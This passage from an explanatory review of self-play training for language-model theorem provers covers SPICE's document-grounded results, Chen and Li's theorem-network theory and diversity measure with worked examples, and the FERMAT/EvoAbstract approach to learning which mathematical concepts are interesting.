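The proposer first used a passage about solar eclipses to generate a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Later in training, it used the same passage to generate a question about how far away a star must be for an imaginary moon to cover it exactly. The solver must set up a proportion to answer the second question.

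On a model with four billion parameters, average accuracy over mathematics and general reasoning rose from 35.8% to 44.9%, compared with 39.5% for R-Zero. In a separate comparison, SPICE reached 43.9% with the documents and 40.7% without them. The choice of documents also affected what the model learned:

| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 53.4% | 29.8% |
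| General only | 44.4% | 37.0% |
| Both | 50.6% | 35.0% |

Liu and colleagues judged these versions by accuracy, not variety. The documents also supply the reference answers, so part of the gain may come from more reliable answers rather than more varied questions. Lean would remove that advantage, since it checks proofs without a reference answer. A formal proposer could still draw ideas from textbooks or research papers, but it would have to turn them into faithful formal statements.

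### Theorems as a network

These experiments show that more varied problems can help, but they don't explain when a proposer will keep finding useful theorems. Chen and Li's network of theorems is an attempt to answer this mathematically. Two theorems x and y may have a link only if

|succ(x, f) − succ(y, f)| ≤ p/2 for every prover f in some class,

where succ(x, f) is the success rate of prover f on theorem x, and p is the success rate at which a theorem counts as provable.

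Training then proceeds in rounds. The prover first learns to prove each of the current theorems, except a small share ε, with probability at least p. The proposer then replaces each theorem with a randomly chosen neighbour. If the prover succeeds on the old theorem with probability p, it succeeds on the neighbour with probability at least p/2, so it will usually find a proof within a few attempts. The new theorems and proofs become the training data for the next round.

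For the number of provable theorems to grow exponentially, the network must be infinite and well connected. When the proposer chooses every neighbour with equal probability, this means that some constant κ satisfies

total number of links at the theorems in A ≤ κ · (number of links leading out of A)

for every finite set of theorems A, where a link between two members of A counts twice on the left. An infinite tree with four links at every theorem meets the condition with κ = 2. An infinite line doesn't meet it for any κ, because only two links lead out of a stretch of the line, however long it is.

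If the condition holds, the guaranteed number of provable theorems after t rounds is proportional to

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t).

With κ = 2 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives (0.95/0.875)^(2t), an increase of about 18% per round, or tenfold in 14 rounds. If ε is above 1/(2κ²), here 0.125, the formula doesn't guarantee any growth.

The number of generated theorems can grow exponentially without any new ideas. For example, adding 1 to both sides of a true equation gives one new theorem, and doubling both sides gives another. Repeating both operations on each new theorem produces 2 theorems, then 4, then 8, but each proof only adds one trivial step to an earlier one.

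### Measuring how far a prover's knowledge reaches

Chen and Li therefore count the theorems within τ links of one the prover can prove, where τ is a small whole number. They treat these as theorems the prover might reach in τ steps of reasoning.

Suppose a network contains three inequalities, A1, A2 and A3, and three theorems about divisibility, B1, B2 and B3. Links join every pair within each group, and one more joins A3 to B3. In one step, a prover that starts with A1 and A2 can reach only the three inequalities, while one that starts with A1 and B1 can reach all six theorems.

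Their diversity measure applies the same idea to the theorems used for training. Draw a theorem from the training distribution D and take τ random steps. If q(x) is the probability of ending at theorem x, the diversity is

Div(D) = 1 / Σ (q(x)² / π(x)),

where π(x) is the share of time that a long random walk spends at x. In a finite network, the highest possible value is 1, which D reaches when q equals π.

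In the example, π is 1/7 for each of the four theorems with two links and 3/14 for A3 and B3, which have three links each. If D chooses A1 and A2 equally often, one random step ends at A1 or A2 with probability ¼ each and at A3 with probability ½. The sum is 7/16 + 7/16 + 7/6, or about 2.04, so the diversity is 0.49. If D instead chooses A1 and B1 equally often, the diversity is 0.69.

At each theorem, Chen and Li's improved proposer sets the probability of moving to each neighbour so that the diversity of the next theorem, by this measure, is as high as possible. From A3, an ordinary random walk goes to A1, A2 and B3 with probability ⅓ each. With τ = 1, the improved proposer goes to B3 with probability 0.49 and to A1 and A2 with about 0.25 each, because A1 and A2 lead mostly to the same theorems. From A1, which has no link to the other group, it goes to A3 with probability 0.66 instead of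 0.5. Starting from A1, it takes 5.1 steps on average to reach a theorem about divisibility, compared with 9 for the ordinary walk.

The advantage grows with group size. For example, a network might have four groups of 100 theorems, with each theorem linked to the other 99 in its group and to one in each of the other groups. The ordinary walk then leaves its group on about 3% of steps (3 in 102), while the improved proposer leaves on roughly 75%. Chen and Li prove such a result for very regular networks like this one, and think it plausible for other networks with clusters.

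The proposer maximizes diversity only locally, one move at a time, but calculating diversity exactly still requires listing every theorem within τ steps of each neighbour. To avoid this, Chen and Li suggest training an embedding model on pairs of theorems. The model learns to give similar vectors to theorems that random walks reach from the same starting point, so the proposer can compare vectors instead of listing theorems.

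The measure also has a weakness, because it counts theorems rather than ideas. In the network of equations made by adding 1 or doubling, every theorem leads to new ones, so measured diversity keeps rising even though the proofs are all alike. Chen and Li show that in well-connected networks, having more provable theorems also increases diversity. The measure therefore helps mainly when the network has poorly connected clusters, and only if those clusters involve different ideas.

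### How realistic the assumptions are

The proposer needs a list of each theorem's neighbours, and every prover in the class must succeed about equally often on any two neighbours. Nobody can check the second requirement for all possible language models. A small change can also make a theorem false, such as replacing "at least 0" with "greater than 0".

Chen and Li give an example in which neighbours are easy to find. In a small version, one theorem is that some power of 2 leaves remainder 9 when divided by 23. The certificate is the exponent 5, since 2⁵ = 32 = 23 + 9. Doubling the remainder gives a neighbour with remainder 18 and exponent 6. A prover that can solve either problem can solve the other by adding 1 to the exponent or subtracting 1 from it, if it finds the connection. But the powers of 2 produce only 11 different remainders, which doubling links in a ring. The network is finite,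 and only two links lead out of any stretch of it, so the theorem about exponential growth doesn't apply here.

The assumptions about neighbours and connectivity are also in tension. Linking less similar theorems makes the network better connected, but makes it less likely that every prover succeeds about equally often on both linked theorems.

A further assumption is that the prover can master each new distribution of theorems from the same number of examples, however far it has moved from the first one. That seems doubtful for a model of fixed size once the theorems become much longer and more complicated.

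Chen and Li report no experiments. STP's steady supply of provable conjectures is consistent with their theory, but also with many others. A direct test could take several provers and many pairs of theorems that a proposer treats as neighbours, and measure how often the two theorems in a pair have similar success rates. Another could compare how many different proof methods appear over a long run with the improved proposer and with an ordinary one.

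Their model also leaves out two features of real proposers. Its proposer doesn't adapt to the current prover, and because it starts from one theorem at a time, it can't combine "X implies Y" and "Y implies Z" into "X implies Z". GAR's fuser was designed for combinations of this kind.

### Learning which ideas are interesting

Even with theorems spread across a network, a proposer still needs a way to judge which parts are worth visiting. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) try to learn such a judgment in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*. Their environment, FERMAT, starts with a few basic concepts and lets a program define new ones, state conjectures about them and call Z3, an automatic solver, to prove or disprove the conjectures.

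For example, one rule turns the relation "x times z equals y" into "x divides y" by requiring only that some z exists. Another rule counts the numbers that divide y, and the numbers with exactly two divisors are the primes. The same rules also produce endless concepts that nobody would want, so the program needs a way to decide which ones to develop further.

Tsoukalas and colleagues learn a scoring function for this purpose, a short Python program that takes a concept and the theory built so far and returns a number for how interesting the concept is. Their method, EvoAbstract, repeatedly uses a language model to write new versions of the best scoring programs and tests them in FERMAT. From time to time, a language model also picks out useful pieces of successful programs and saves them for later versions. People can read these programs to see what they reward, which is harder with a language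 model's judgments.

A scoring program does well if it leads FERMAT to rediscover well-known concepts from a fixed list. Tsoukalas and colleagues tested the method in elementary number theory and in finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. They report that the learned programs led to considerably better discovery than hand-written scoring rules.

Rediscovery is an objective test, but it rewards only ideas that mathematicians have already found important, so a valuable new concept gets no more credit than a useless one. The approach also has a different purpose from the diversity measures, since a scoring program could do well by staying in one productive area.

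Z3 does the proving in FERMAT and doesn't learn, so the method doesn't show whether interesting theorems are better practice for a prover. But FERMAT does define new concepts, which gives it a source of variety that STP and Minimo lack, since they only propose theorems about existing concepts. A new definition can lead to many theorems that need different proofs, though a proposer could also use definitions to restate old theorems under new names.
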